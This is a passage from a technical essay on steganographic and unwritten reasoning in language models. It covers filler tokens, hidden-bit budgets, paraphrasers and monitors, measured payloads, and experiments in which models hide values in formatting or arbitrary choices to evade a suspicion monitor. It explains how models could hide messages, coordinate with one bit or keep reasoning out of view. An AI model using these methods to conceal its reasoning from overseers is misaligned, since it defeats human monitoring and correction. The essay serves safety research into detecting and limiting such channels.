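If the model is the hider, replaying it only reproduces the same text, including the payload. Greedy decoding can even make hiding easier. Under random sampling, a model has to raise a word's probability close to 1 to be sure of getting it, which lowers the entropy, a drop that a monitor can detect. Under greedy decoding, a probability of 0.51 against 0.49 is enough, and the entropy hardly changes. The change would show only in a comparison with a reference model without the hidden code, which would give the other word the higher probability.

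## Does a limit on hidden bits limit hidden reasoning?

A limit on hidden bits does not cover reasoning that a model never writes down. A capable model asked for 17 times 6 can answer "102" straight away, because it does the multiplication in its layers. The limit is therefore less reassuring the more reasoning a model can do without using its text as working memory.

### How far one pass can go

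A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, which takes the tokens so far and produces probabilities for the next token. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another usually has to wait for a later layer. The serial depth of a calculation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. If each layer handles one step, a model with 60 layers can complete a chain of 60 steps in one pass.

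Extra tokens lengthen the chain of steps only if they pass on intermediate results. At a later position in the text, layer 20 can use results from earlier positions, but only those from layers below 20. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only through a written token. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore manage a chain of about T × L steps if its tokens pass on intermediate results, but only L steps if they don't. For 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, the limits are about 60,000 steps and 60 steps.

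Some problems need more depth than others. The lamp problem from the earlier examples needs very little, because a model can count all the flips in parallel and check whether the total is odd. A shell game is harder. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the model has to read a long list of rearrangements and say where the ball ends up. The model can't solve this by counting, because the order of the rearrangements matters.

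According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), a transformer that writes no intermediate results can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in this class if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it using a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The shell game lies outside TC⁰ if a widely believed conjecture is true. A transformer with a long enough chain of thought can solve problems outside TC⁰.

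This limit holds for inputs of unlimited length, and a real model may not reach it until its input is very long. In the shell game, a model could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A thousand rearrangements would take only about ten rounds, which might fit into 60 layers. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for following an arbitrary computer program, where each step can depend on everything the program has done so far.

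### Dots in place of reasoning

Tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 in 2023 found no benefit from filler tokens, which are meaningless tokens, such as dots, that take the place of written reasoning. Pfau and colleagues wanted to know whether transformers could not use filler tokens or had just not learned to. They trained a small transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model sees a list of numbers such as 01, 10, 73 and 27 and has to say whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. Here the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do their second digits.

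The model solved the puzzle with 100% accuracy when it had dots between the question and the answer. Without dots, it failed on the longer lists, even after five times as much training. On a second puzzle, which involved matching pairs, filler tokens brought accuracy to 94%.

The dots help because each one gives the model another position to calculate in. At each dot the model can add one pair of numbers, and in the next layer it can check whether any third number cancels the sum. A list of twelve numbers has 66 pairs, and the model can work on them all at once. The dots are the same for every puzzle, so their payload is zero.

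The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that broke the puzzle into independent parts. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach it to use them. Dots also add no serial depth, and Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer stays within TC⁰ even if the number of filler tokens grows as a power of the input's length.

Larger models have since learned to use filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested large open models on short problems that they had to answer without written reasoning. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. It also raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% when the model had to add a number to a remembered fact, such as Mozart's age at death, but only from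 21% to 24% when it had to add two remembered facts. Filler did not improve Qwen3 480B's accuracy on addition.

A model can also produce the filler itself. When the experimenters told Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, not to reason in words and showed it examples, it wrote filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25.

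Brauer and colleagues then examined the activations with the logit lens, which translates a model's half-finished calculations into the tokens they most resemble. The intermediate results of the equations appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answers immediately, but they were spread out over the dots. This fits the theory that filler adds room but not depth. When the model reasoned in words, each intermediate result appeared just before the model wrote it.

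To check that the answer depended on these activations, they copied the activations at the dots from one problem into another. This changed the answer in about 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the exact answer to the problem the activations came from. Using another language model to interpret the readings, they recovered between 82% and 94% of the intermediate values from the activations, without knowing the correct values in advance. A developer may therefore be able to read reasoning that leaves no trace in the text. But these were short problems with clear intermediate values, and a vague plan would be harder to recognise in a list of tokens.

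A row of dots would alert any monitor, but Pfau and colleagues note that other text can also serve as filler, such as "Lorem ipsum" or a repetition of the question. The text only has to be easy to produce, so an ordinary chain of thought about an easy task might qualify. The number of positions available for parallel calculation grows in proportion to n. The square-root law doesn't limit this growth, because the text can be exactly what an honest model would write. In the tests by Brauer and colleagues, however, the gains levelled off and then shrank when the filler became very long.

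### What makes models better at reasoning without writing

In its November 2026 study of the model lifecycle, OpenAI tracked how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote affect two proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and CoT controllability is how well it can shape its chain of thought on request.

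No-CoT capability and controllability correspond roughly to the two ways of hiding reasoning. A model with high no-CoT capability can leave more of its reasoning unwritten, without hiding any bits in the text. A model that does hide bits in its words has to control those words while it reasons, which is closer to what controllability measures.

OpenAI found that no-CoT capability improves as the perplexity of the base model falls. The base model is the model after pretraining, which has only taught it to predict text. Its perplexity is e raised to its average surprise per token, so a perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some architecture changes also improve no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls no-CoT capability and controllability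 imperfect proxies, but bases its prediction that monitoring will become harder on them.

Controllability was initially low. The 13 reasoning models OpenAI tested in March 2026 followed instructions about their chains of thought between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often noted in their chains of thought that they were failing to comply, but still didn't comply. A model that cannot follow an explicit instruction about its wording would presumably struggle to maintain a hidden code. But these models predate GPT-6 Astra, and a code learned in training might not depend on a model's ability to follow instructions.

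The link with perplexity is awkward for developers, because pretraining mainly aims to lower perplexity. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the finished model's no-CoT capability, and asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. The correlation can't show how much of the effect comes from better prediction itself, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger.

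A change of architecture could improve no-CoT capability suddenly rather than gradually. A looped transformer can feed the output of its layers back into them any number of times before it writes a token, so it can lengthen its chain of calculations without using the text. draganover cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.

Liu (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, describes a looped model with only 7 million parameters that solves 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. Its results kept improving beyond 20,000 internal steps. Earlier looped models tended to overwrite correct deductions with later errors, and could undo a finished solution, so Liu added a mechanism that learns which past results to keep. Korbak and colleagues claim that hard enough tasks force a model to use its chain of thought as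 working memory, but this depends on the limited depth of ordinary transformers. Although a Sudoku solver is very different from a language model that makes plans, a looped model can do without the text for as long as its loops stay reliable.

The UK's AI Security Institute sees a similar trend in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

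### A budget for hidden steps

In an ordinary transformer, a limit on hidden bits does restrict one kind of hidden reasoning, the kind that needs more depth than a single pass provides. At the end of each pass, the model has to hand its intermediate result on to the next one through the text. If each hand-off takes s bits, the hider in the worked example, with its payload of 0.117√n bits, can make

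0.117√n / s hand-offs in total, or 0.117 / (s√n) per token

With s = 2, which is enough to distinguish four possibilities, the limit of about 11.7 bits in 10,000 tokens allows five complete hand-offs. The limit of 117 bits in a million tokens allows 58. The longer text therefore has about a tenth as many hidden steps per token.

| What each step hands on | Bits | Hidden steps in 10,000 tokens | Hidden steps in 1,000,000 tokens |
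|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a lamp is on | 1 | 11 | 117 |
| One of four options | 2 | 5 | 58 |
| Which of five cups hides the ball | 2.3 | 5 | 50 |
| The order of five different balls | 6.9 | 1 | 16 |
| A number from 1 to 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

Open reasoning is much faster than hidden reasoning. If a model spends 20 tokens on each written step, it can take 500 steps in 10,000 tokens and 50,000 steps in a million. At two bits per step, hidden reasoning is about a hundred times slower than open reasoning in the shorter text and nearly nine hundred times slower in the longer one.

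These figures assume that every token offers an even choice between two words. If only a fifth of tokens do, the 58 steps in a million tokens become 26. But a perfectly secure hider with 0.5 bits of entropy per token could take 2,500 two-bit steps in 10,000 tokens, and that number would grow in proportion to the length of the text.

The budget also limits the number of hand-offs, but a model can do a lot of work between them. If it can follow ten rearrangements of the cups in one pass, 50 hand-offs connect 51 passes, enough to follow the ball through 510 rearrangements. A hand-off can also leave out any part of the result that the next pass can look up or recompute from the question, so s is the conditional entropy H(result | what the next pass can work out for itself). If that pass can rule out all but two of the five cups, one bit is enough.

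A model may not need the text to store small intermediate results. Suppose every result in a chain of steps has one of four values, and the model knows the rule for each step from the start. It can then work out in parallel what each step would produce for each of the four values, and combine these small tables in pairs, as in the shell game. A thousand steps take about ten rounds of combining, though a model might not learn this method. With 20-bit results, it would have to prepare about a million cases for every step, which is hardly practical. So a model is most likely to need its text as working memory when intermediate results are large, which is also when a small payload runs out soonest.

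A limit on hidden bits gives no protection against reasoning that an agent can write openly. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out which of its computers lack the latest security update. An honest agent lists them, and so does an agent that wants to break into them. The two lists have the same distribution, and neither has a payload. The dishonest agent can use its list in later steps, and has to hide only the reasoning that the assigned task doesn't require.

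### How many bits would do harm?

A developer could use such a budget by estimating how much hidden communication a dangerous project needs and keeping the capacity below that. To make the estimate, the developer could train models to carry out a comparable project while exchanging as few bits as possible, and find the number of bits below which they fail. The case for this approach is that complicated plans take many bits to describe. The 117 bits in the worked example are too few to explain a newly discovered software flaw to a model that knows nothing of it.

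However, a single bit may be enough for copies of a model to coordinate. If they already share a plan, they need only a signal to act. Similarly, if a model works out early in a run that nobody is testing it, it needs only one bit to pass this on to its later steps, and that bit could change everything it does afterwards.

The square-root law does not prevent a model from hiding a signal of this size. In the worked example, hiding about one bit takes three replaced words. These add about 0.0003 nats of relative entropy in a text with 10,000 choices, and about 0.000003 in one with a million. The evidence falls in proportion to 1/n because the payload stays the same while the innocent text around it grows, so a model with only one bit to hide is harder to detect in a longer transcript.

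The two sides have different kinds of information in mind. Copies of a model share everything they learned in training, so they don't need to communicate a plan that each would come up with independently. Picking one of a thousand such plans takes ten bits, however long the plan is. But when one copy discovers a fact during its work, it has to send that fact to the others before they can use it. A random password of 12 characters from an alphabet of 64 takes 72 bits, which is six times what the worked example allows in 10,000 tokens, though less than it allows in a million. A limit on hidden bits can therefore slow down models that try to build up new knowledge secretly, but it can't stop them from sending a signal whose meaning they already share.

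### Agreeing on a key with oneself

Sending even one hidden bit requires a shared code, and a sceptic can argue that models have no way to agree on one. Alice and Bob could agree on a code when they met before their arrest, but two models that have never communicated would each have to predict which code the other would use. The monitor could get the same prediction from a copy of either model. If the models share no secret key, the monitor can also run the decoding method itself.

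The objection is much weaker for a model that writes to itself, because the writer and reader have the same weights. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, an early post, describes how steganography could arise without the model intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a model sees a useful hint at the first step of a task and then loses access to it. Its phrasing varies at random, and in some successful runs the phrasing happens to match the hint. The post suggests that if developers train the model on its successful runs, this match can grow stronger until later steps rely on it.

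Developers often penalise a model during training for moving away from its original distribution, measured by relative entropy. A commenter on the post objected that this penalty applies to any change of wording, even one that preserves the meaning. The reply was that a code would develop where the penalty is smallest, in places where the original model gave several words similar probabilities. Raising a word's probability from 50% to 60% adds about 0.02 nats of relative entropy, while raising it from 1% to 11% adds about 0.17.

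Another commenter asked why a model would hide a useful fact when it could state it openly and use it at the next step. In most tasks, it would gain nothing by hiding the fact. Encoding it helps only if something discourages stating it openly, such as a penalty on certain thoughts or a limit on length.

A model's limited depth also makes hidden reasoning harder. To decode a message hidden with a high-capacity method, a model needs the probabilities it gave to its earlier tokens, which are available only after the final layer. In a single pass, it would have to reconstruct those probabilities in its lower layers, do the next step of reasoning, and encode the result. If decoding and encoding took 20 layers each, a 60-layer model would have 20 left for reasoning. A simple code, such as one word for yes and another for no, leaves more layers free but is easier to detect.

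The developer can also remove the advantage of shared weights. A third commenter proposed having separately trained models take turns writing a chain of thought. The sender and the receiver would then be different models again, and they would need a common code without having agreed on one beforehand.

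## How much information have models hidden in tests?

Most experiments give the sender and the receiver a code instead of having them agree on one, so the results show how much a model can hide when it already has a code. These results are hard to compare with each other or with the square-root law, because researchers report payloads per token, per kilobyte or per answer, and rarely state the monitor's false alarm rate.

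### What survives a paraphraser

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, tested a defence in which a weaker model paraphrases each text before anyone uses it. Paraphrasing should keep the meaning but change the wording, where a hidden message would be. The paraphraser has to be weak enough that the developer can trust it not to recognise the message and pass it on. In most of the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers and GPT-3.5 paraphrased them.

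In each trial, the sender answered a question while hiding a random string of n bits, the paraphraser rewrote the answer, and the receiver tried to recover the string. The questions were 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics problems. Roger and Greenblatt designed the hiding methods themselves, and the methods could use arbitrary programs. They expected these methods to hide more information than the models of the time could hide unaided.

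If the receiver gets the whole string right in a fraction f of the answers, they estimate the payload in bits per answer as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

The formula treats a string with any mistake as completely lost, so it can underestimate the payload. When n is large, C is roughly fn.

Some methods carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality before paraphrasing, but almost all of them carried less than 2 bits afterwards. The average answer was 750 to 1,300 bytes long, depending on the model and type of question. Two bits in 750 bytes is a little under 3 bits per kilobyte, the paper's headline figure.

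Some messages may arrive complete even when the average is this low. By the formula, an average of 2 bits per answer could mean that a 30-bit message arrives intact in 8% of answers and is lost in the rest. A sender that kept repeating the message would typically get it through within about a dozen answers, but the receiver would also have to tell the intact copy from the garbled ones.

Even a good paraphraser lets some long messages through. Suppose the paraphraser and the receiver each detect an n-bit message in a fraction q of answers, independently of each other. The message arrives only if the paraphraser misses it and the receiver detects it, so the average payload is about nq(1 − q) bits per answer, or 2.7 bits when n = 30 and q = 0.9.

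Roger and Greenblatt therefore added a monitor. GPT-3.5 rated how suspicious each answer looked, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted against the hiding method. This ruled out the most blatant methods, but a more cautious one still carried about 2 bits per answer. The paper reports average suspicion scores rather than a false alarm rate, so we can't tell how many innocent answers the monitor would have flagged.

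Paraphrasing can also make a model's work worse. It hardly affected the mathematics answers but lowered performance on the general instructions by 8%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports a larger effect on agents working together to program simple games. Without paraphrasing, they succeeded fully in 15 of 50 attempts and failed in 16. When a paraphraser that knew the context rewrote their messages, they succeeded in 3 and failed in 33. Some hidden channels remained despite the paraphrasing.

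A developer can also use paraphrasing to test whether a model is hiding useful information unprompted. If later steps depend on the exact wording, rewriting it should make the answers worse. Roger and Greenblatt cite earlier work finding that the exact phrasing of a chain of thought made no difference on mathematics and logic problems, and conclude that the models of 2023 were probably not encoding their reasoning there.

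The evidence on later reasoning models is mixed. A reader commenting on the post *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* welcomed its finding that training on paraphrased chains of thought did not hurt performance, but noted that an exploratory test of paraphrasing while the model was still reasoning had a worse result. The original wording may have carried information, or the paraphraser may have introduced mistakes.

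### Bits per kilobyte and other units

Three bits per kilobyte is a linear rate. At about four bytes per token, it allows 120 bits in a text of 10,000 tokens and 12,000 bits in a million. In the worked example, the square-root law allowed 12 and 117 bits at those lengths. Paraphrasing would limit that hider more than the square-root law does only in texts shorter than about 100 tokens.

A paraphraser rewrites every text, so it destroys most of any payload without having to detect it, as a monitor must. Its limit therefore also applies to a perfectly secure hider, which the square-root law does not restrict. This limit grows linearly with the length of the text because a small payload survives in each kilobyte.

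However, Roger and Greenblatt measured this rate only in answers of about a kilobyte, and several of their methods hid one message per answer. If such a method hid only one message in an answer ten times as long, its rate per kilobyte would fall to a tenth. Roger and Greenblatt suggest paraphrasing a long chain of thought at several points to limit how much information passes from each part to the next.

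A rate per kilobyte is also hard to interpret without knowing the entropy of the text. The answers of Llama 2, one of the models in the tests, had more than 600 bits of entropy per kilobyte, so 3 bits is about half a percent of the total. The reasoning of the two open models that Yang and colleagues measured has only about 75 bits per kilobyte, and 3 bits would be 4% of that.

Researchers usually measure the capacity of text steganography in bits per token. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* recommends also dividing the payload by the available entropy, to compare models more fairly. Purpose-built systems such as Yan and Murawaki's reach about 100% on this second measure, but Roger and Greenblatt point out that high-capacity methods are usually not designed to survive changes to the text.

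Anwar and colleagues measure the advantage of knowing the code in percentage points of accuracy. If a text raises accuracy by 30 points for a receiver who knows the code and by 6 points for an equally capable reader who doesn't, the "steganographic gap" is 24 points. No general formula converts this gap into bits, because one hidden bit can raise accuracy on a yes-or-no question from 50% to 100%, while a hundred bits unrelated to the question would not raise it at all.

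### Short phrases and extra help

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian et al., 2025) tested whether leading models could pass short messages inside ordinary-looking answers. The messages came from a set of 412 phrases, each one to four words long and at most 20 characters. Under standard conditions, the models could not hide even these from a monitor. They succeeded only with extra help, such as private space to prepare and a code agreed in advance.

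A developer can deny a model private space by monitoring everything it writes. Advance agreement between writer and reader is harder to rule out, especially when a model writes to itself. Zolkowski and colleagues concluded that models at the time probably could not get past well-designed monitors, but that this could change. Developers have released much stronger models since.

### What an end-to-end score leaves out

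Studies of this kind usually report an end-to-end score, the share of messages that the receiver recovers. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, from October 2026, examines the sender, the receiver and the monitor separately. The researchers gave three smaller commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) phrases from the same collection and one of six codes. Each model wrote 2,400 answers with hidden phrases and then tried to recover the phrases. Gemini recovered 89% of its phrases, Claude 59% and GPT 53%.

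The researchers also wrote a program that was given the phrase and checked whether it was in the text. It found 168 phrases that the receiver had missed. In another test, all three models tried to decode the same 158 texts, most of which Gemini had written. Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT 19 and Claude 1. Testing only with Claude as the receiver would have suggested that these texts carried almost nothing. If the receiver cannot guess the message, an end-to-end score is therefore a lower limit on the payload, because a better receiver may recover more from the same text.

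The checking program missed some hidden phrases too. The models hid 706 phrases in patterns their instructions did not specify, and Gemini hid 675 of these. The researchers discovered some of these patterns only by examining the texts. When they extended the program to cover them, Gemini rose from last to first in the share of phrases the program could confirm. In 946 other cases, the receiver recovered the phrase but the program still could not find it.

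The score can overstate the payload when the receiver can guess. The researchers changed one character of the hidden phrase in each of 58 texts, and Gemini returned the original phrase 44 times and the altered one only 4 times. Many of the changes produced misspellings, which Gemini may have corrected using its knowledge of what a phrase should look like.

Guessing also makes it hard to say how many bits a phrase contains. One answer spelled out the 12 characters of "serene lakes" in 96 binary symbols, one per word. Counting each symbol as a bit gives a payload of 1 bit per word. For a receiver who knows the collection of 412 phrases, the payload is at most 0.09 bits per word, because picking one of them takes at most 8.7 bits.

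A separate test measured hidden information more clearly by using short strings of bits. Models hid two to five bits in an answer by choosing between pairs of words. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, recovered 91.7% of the two-bit messages and 89.5% of the five-bit ones. Its payload, calculated with Roger and Greenblatt's formula, was 1.5 bits per answer for the two-bit messages and 4.0 for the five-bit ones.

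However, in only 39% of the five-bit answers, the text followed the code exactly and Qwen recovered the message. Counting only those answers would give a payload of 1.0 bits. If the experimenters chose the bits at random, 4.0 bits is closer to the truth, because a receiver could hardly guess five bits correctly so often.

The monitor was a language model that scored each text from 0 to 10 without knowing the code. Its AUC was 0.98 for one pattern that Gemini used and 0.72 for another, although Gemini had followed the same instructions for both. The study does not fix a false alarm rate, but if the scores were roughly normal with equal spread, a monitor that flags 5% of clean texts would catch about 90% of the texts with the first pattern and 21% of those with the second. The end-to-end scores do not show this difference, because Gemini recovered nearly all the messages in both groups.

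In a few other tests, texts with a hidden message looked less suspicious to the monitor than ordinary answers, and the AUC fell as low as 0.22. A monitor that flagged the least suspicious texts instead would have had an AUC of 0.78, so the texts with hidden messages may still be detectable. However, part of the difference between the two groups may come from their topics, because the ordinary answers did not respond to exactly the same prompts.

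The table includes two earlier results for comparison, Wilson's tweets and the MEC-LLM system.

| Test | Payload | Length of text | Monitor | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roger and Greenblatt, after paraphrasing | Almost always under 2 bits per answer | About 750 to 1,300 bytes | GPT-3.5, scoring suspicion | Not given |
| *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, phrases | At most 8.7 bits per answer for a receiver who knows the collection | One answer (at least 96 words in the example) | Language model, AUC 0.72 and 0.98 for two patterns | None fixed |
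| Wilson, largest √N payload | 18 bits in 20 tweets, 57 bits in 200 | 20 to 200 tweets | Trained classifier | Given only as part of an average error |
| MEC-LLM | 1.8 bits per token, or about 0.8 allowing for errors | About 71 tokens | Trained classifier, AUC 0.62 | None fixed |

### The missing measurement

None of these tests shows how a language model's payload grows with the length of its text. That would require measuring the largest payload at several lengths while keeping the monitor's error rates fixed. *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography* studies this relationship for images and reports that one generalisation of the square-root law did not seem tight enough at realistic sizes. No comparable study seems to exist for text from language models.

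Some studies have measured detection at different lengths. *OD-Stega* (2024) reports that detectors were more accurate on texts of 100 tokens than on texts of 25. The detectors in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024) were at least 90% accurate on sentences of more than 20 tokens. *Effective Steganography Detection Based On Data Compression* (2011) describes a method for detecting the output of older text-generating programs. The method's false alarm and miss rates added up to 12.61% on 5 kilobytes of text and 0.43% on 40 kilobytes. All three studies show that evidence accumulates with length, but none shows how far the payload would have to fall to cancel the monitor's gain.

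*Semantic Length Limits in LLM Based Steganography*, by Stinebrickner, Mantzaris and Ghantous, reports 2,600 trials with 10 to 500 tokens, run to find the length at which a hiding method breaks down. That length varied from 20 to 450 tokens, depending only on the scenario. Wilson came closest to the missing measurement, which is the payload at a fixed error, but he set the payload by a rule and measured the error, and he used tweets written by people.

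The experiment could use chains of thought of at least 100,000 tokens and shorter excerpts from them. If the longer texts came from harder tasks than the shorter ones, subject matter would change along with length. The excerpts should come from all parts of a text, because models usually become more predictable as they write.

The experimenters would then use a fixed method to hide random bits in half of the texts at each length. They would count only the bits that the best available receiver recovers, and use a checking program to find out whether the sender or the receiver caused any losses.

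The experimenters would train a new monitor for each length and set its threshold so that it flags 5% of clean texts it has not seen. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) describes a similar calibration, using groups of agents that are not colluding. The experimenters would then adjust the payload, retraining the monitor each time, until it misses half of the altered texts.

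These error rates allow payloads large enough to measure. They give the hider in the worked example a budget of about 1.35 nats instead of 0.02, which allows a payload of about 30 bits in 1,000 tokens if every token offers a choice between two equally likely words.

If M is the payload at length n, the experimenters would fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log M = a + b log n

The table shows what three growth rules would predict for the payload and the slope b, starting from 30 bits.

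| Growth of the payload | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √n | 30 bits | 96 bits | 305 bits | 0.5 |
| √n·log n | 30 bits | 129 bits | 508 bits | about 0.61 |
| n | 30 bits | 305 bits | 3,050 bits | 1 |

With 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered texts at each length, random variation would change each measured payload by about 5%, assuming that the monitor's scores are roughly normal and that their average shifts in proportion to the payload. Measurements this precise would be enough to tell all three slopes apart. An imperfectly trained monitor is a more serious source of error, because its weaknesses may depend on length.

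A slope of 0.5 would fit the square-root law. A slope of 1 would mean that the hider can keep up a constant rate, but it would not show why. The hider may match the cover distribution, or differences between clean texts may mask its changes at every length. The monitor may also fail to use the extra evidence in long texts, as may have happened in the neural-network tests on images. Experimenters could check for this failure by repeating the measurement with a monitor that computes exact token probabilities from the unaltered model. If the slope then fell towards 0.5, the text contained evidence that the first monitor missed.

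Even a perfectly secure hider would produce a slope of 0.5 if the text's total entropy grew only like √n, as in Hilberg's conjecture. The experimenters should therefore also plot the payload against each text's total entropy. On that plot, a hider limited only by entropy would have a slope of 1.

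## Can models reason inside innocent-looking text?

In most of those tests, the sender had the whole message before it started writing. A model that reasons inside an innocent-looking text has to work out the message as it writes, because each piece depends on the one before. In the soup recipe that tracks a lamp, the model has to read one vegetable and choose the next within the depth of a single forward pass. Hidden messaging and encoded reasoning each require only part of this work.

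| Job within one forward pass | Hidden messaging | Encoded reasoning | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover the last result from the text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Work out the next result | No | Yes | Yes |
| Put the result into code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the innocent text | Yes | No | Yes |

Schulz and colleagues suspect that steganographic reasoning is hard because a model has to do all four jobs at once. In their experiments, models learned the two simpler behaviours easily and the combination slowly or not at all, though the experiments weren't designed to test this explanation.

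### Messages are easy, hidden steps are not

Each experiment on steganographic reasoning paired an ordinary request with a hidden side task: the lamp problem, the shell game with five cups, or a running sum in which only the remainder after division by three counts. Schulz and colleagues switched off the models' chains of thought and looked for hidden reasoning in the answers, so that poor control over the chain of thought could not explain a failure. In most tests they also supplied the code, which usually put the hidden values into the answer's formatting without changing its wording. To test hidden messaging, they gave the model the values in the prompt so that it didn't have to work them out. GPT-5-mini, as the monitor, rated how suspicious each answer looked.

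A model that encodes values correctly in its text might only be copying results from its layers, rather than reasoning through the text. Schulz and colleagues therefore compared each model's accuracy on the side task with its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. Only a gain over that baseline shows that the text served as working memory.

The first experiments used prompting. Eight leading models received a description of the code and two worked examples, and then had to hide ten values in an answer. Several combinations of model and code were both accurate and inconspicuous in hidden messaging, but essentially none were in steganographic reasoning. In the latter, the models encoded the first few values correctly and did no better than chance on the rest, which suggests that they had worked out those few steps internally and were only copying them. On the shell game, no model's steganographic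 reasoning beat its baseline. GPT-5.5 beat its baseline with an undisguised code, but it never managed the disguised version, however many examples it saw.

These results weaken the best evidence for steganographic reasoning in the earlier paper *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, in which a model tracked a two-valued variable through a few updates. Schulz and colleagues repeated the test and concluded that the small gain probably did not come from steganographic reasoning.

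Reinforcement learning produced the same ordering. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, learned encoded reasoning on a five-step lamp problem almost immediately and hidden messaging within about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps, its steganographic reasoning was still 69% accurate. Getting two of the five states right and guessing the other three would score 70%, and the model encoded the first state correctly but was near chance from the third onwards. The monitor's penalty for looking suspicious does not explain the failure, because it also applied to hidden messaging. By the end of training, the answers looked entirely innocent but contained hardly any hidden reasoning.

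Finally, Schulz and colleagues trained six open models on finished examples of each behaviour. A model trained this way doesn't have to discover the behaviour by trial and error, so a failure is stronger evidence that it can't learn it. Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 training steps. The table shows how many steps the models needed to get 95% of the hidden values correct for the other two behaviours.

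| Model | Running sum, messaging | Running sum, steganographic reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 (40% correct) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 (50%) |
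| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 (36%) | Not tested | Not tested |

Guessing would give 33% on the running sum and 20% on the shell game. When a model learned steganographic reasoning, it needed 2.4 to 20 times as much training as it had for messaging. Two of the failures are less informative than the others because Inkling's run and Qwen's run on the shell game stopped after only twice the training that messaging had needed.

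Three models learned to hide the shell game sooner than the running sum, even though the shell game is harder to solve without writing anything down. The two tests used different formatting features, and the same three models also learned messaging sooner in the shell game. So how well a code suits a model may matter more than how difficult the calculation is.

To test whether the successful models used their hidden results, the experimenters changed one value in the middle of a text. Beyond the first three or four positions, no model returned to the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward, and others produced values that fitted neither the correct sequence nor the one that followed from the error. Schulz and colleagues consider this good but not conclusive evidence of reasoning through the text, because an altered text is unlike anything the model would have written itself.

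### Covers made of arbitrary choices

Steganographic reasoning was much easier when the cover was a knapsack problem, in which a model chooses which of several weighted items to pack. The model tries several packings and keeps the best, and it hardly matters which ones it tries. It can therefore use those choices to record hidden values without disturbing the main task, which almost eliminates the fourth job in the table.

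On this cover, GPT-5.5 tracked the lamp through 24 flips given only instructions and examples. It got the final state right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The other eight models failed. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 100% accuracy on nine-step problems after about twenty training steps.

That run rewarded the model for every correct hidden value, which no developer would do by accident, so Schulz and colleagues repeated it with a reward for the final answer only. The same model stayed at chance, but a much larger one, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, reached 100% within 30 steps. It began to use the code because doing so helped it get the answer right, though it did not have to invent the code because the prompt described it.

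To hide the lamp's 24 states, which amount to 24 bits, the hider in the worked example would need about 42,000 choices between two words, far more than a list of packings offers. But if an honest model's choices of trial packings looked like coin tosses, and the hidden states did too, the hiding would be perfectly secure and the square-root law would not apply. Arbitrary choices are therefore convenient for the model and difficult for the monitor, largely because nothing in the task determines them.

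Real models probably do not choose packings this evenly. A monitor that knew the side task could also compare the packings with the correct states of the lamp, because the model in these tests had no key to scramble them.

Schulz and colleagues point out that agent transcripts are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program, and recommend that monitors give them particular attention. A developer could also remove some of these choices, for example with a program that renames variables by a fixed rule before the agent rereads its code.

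### What a model learns when developers penalise words

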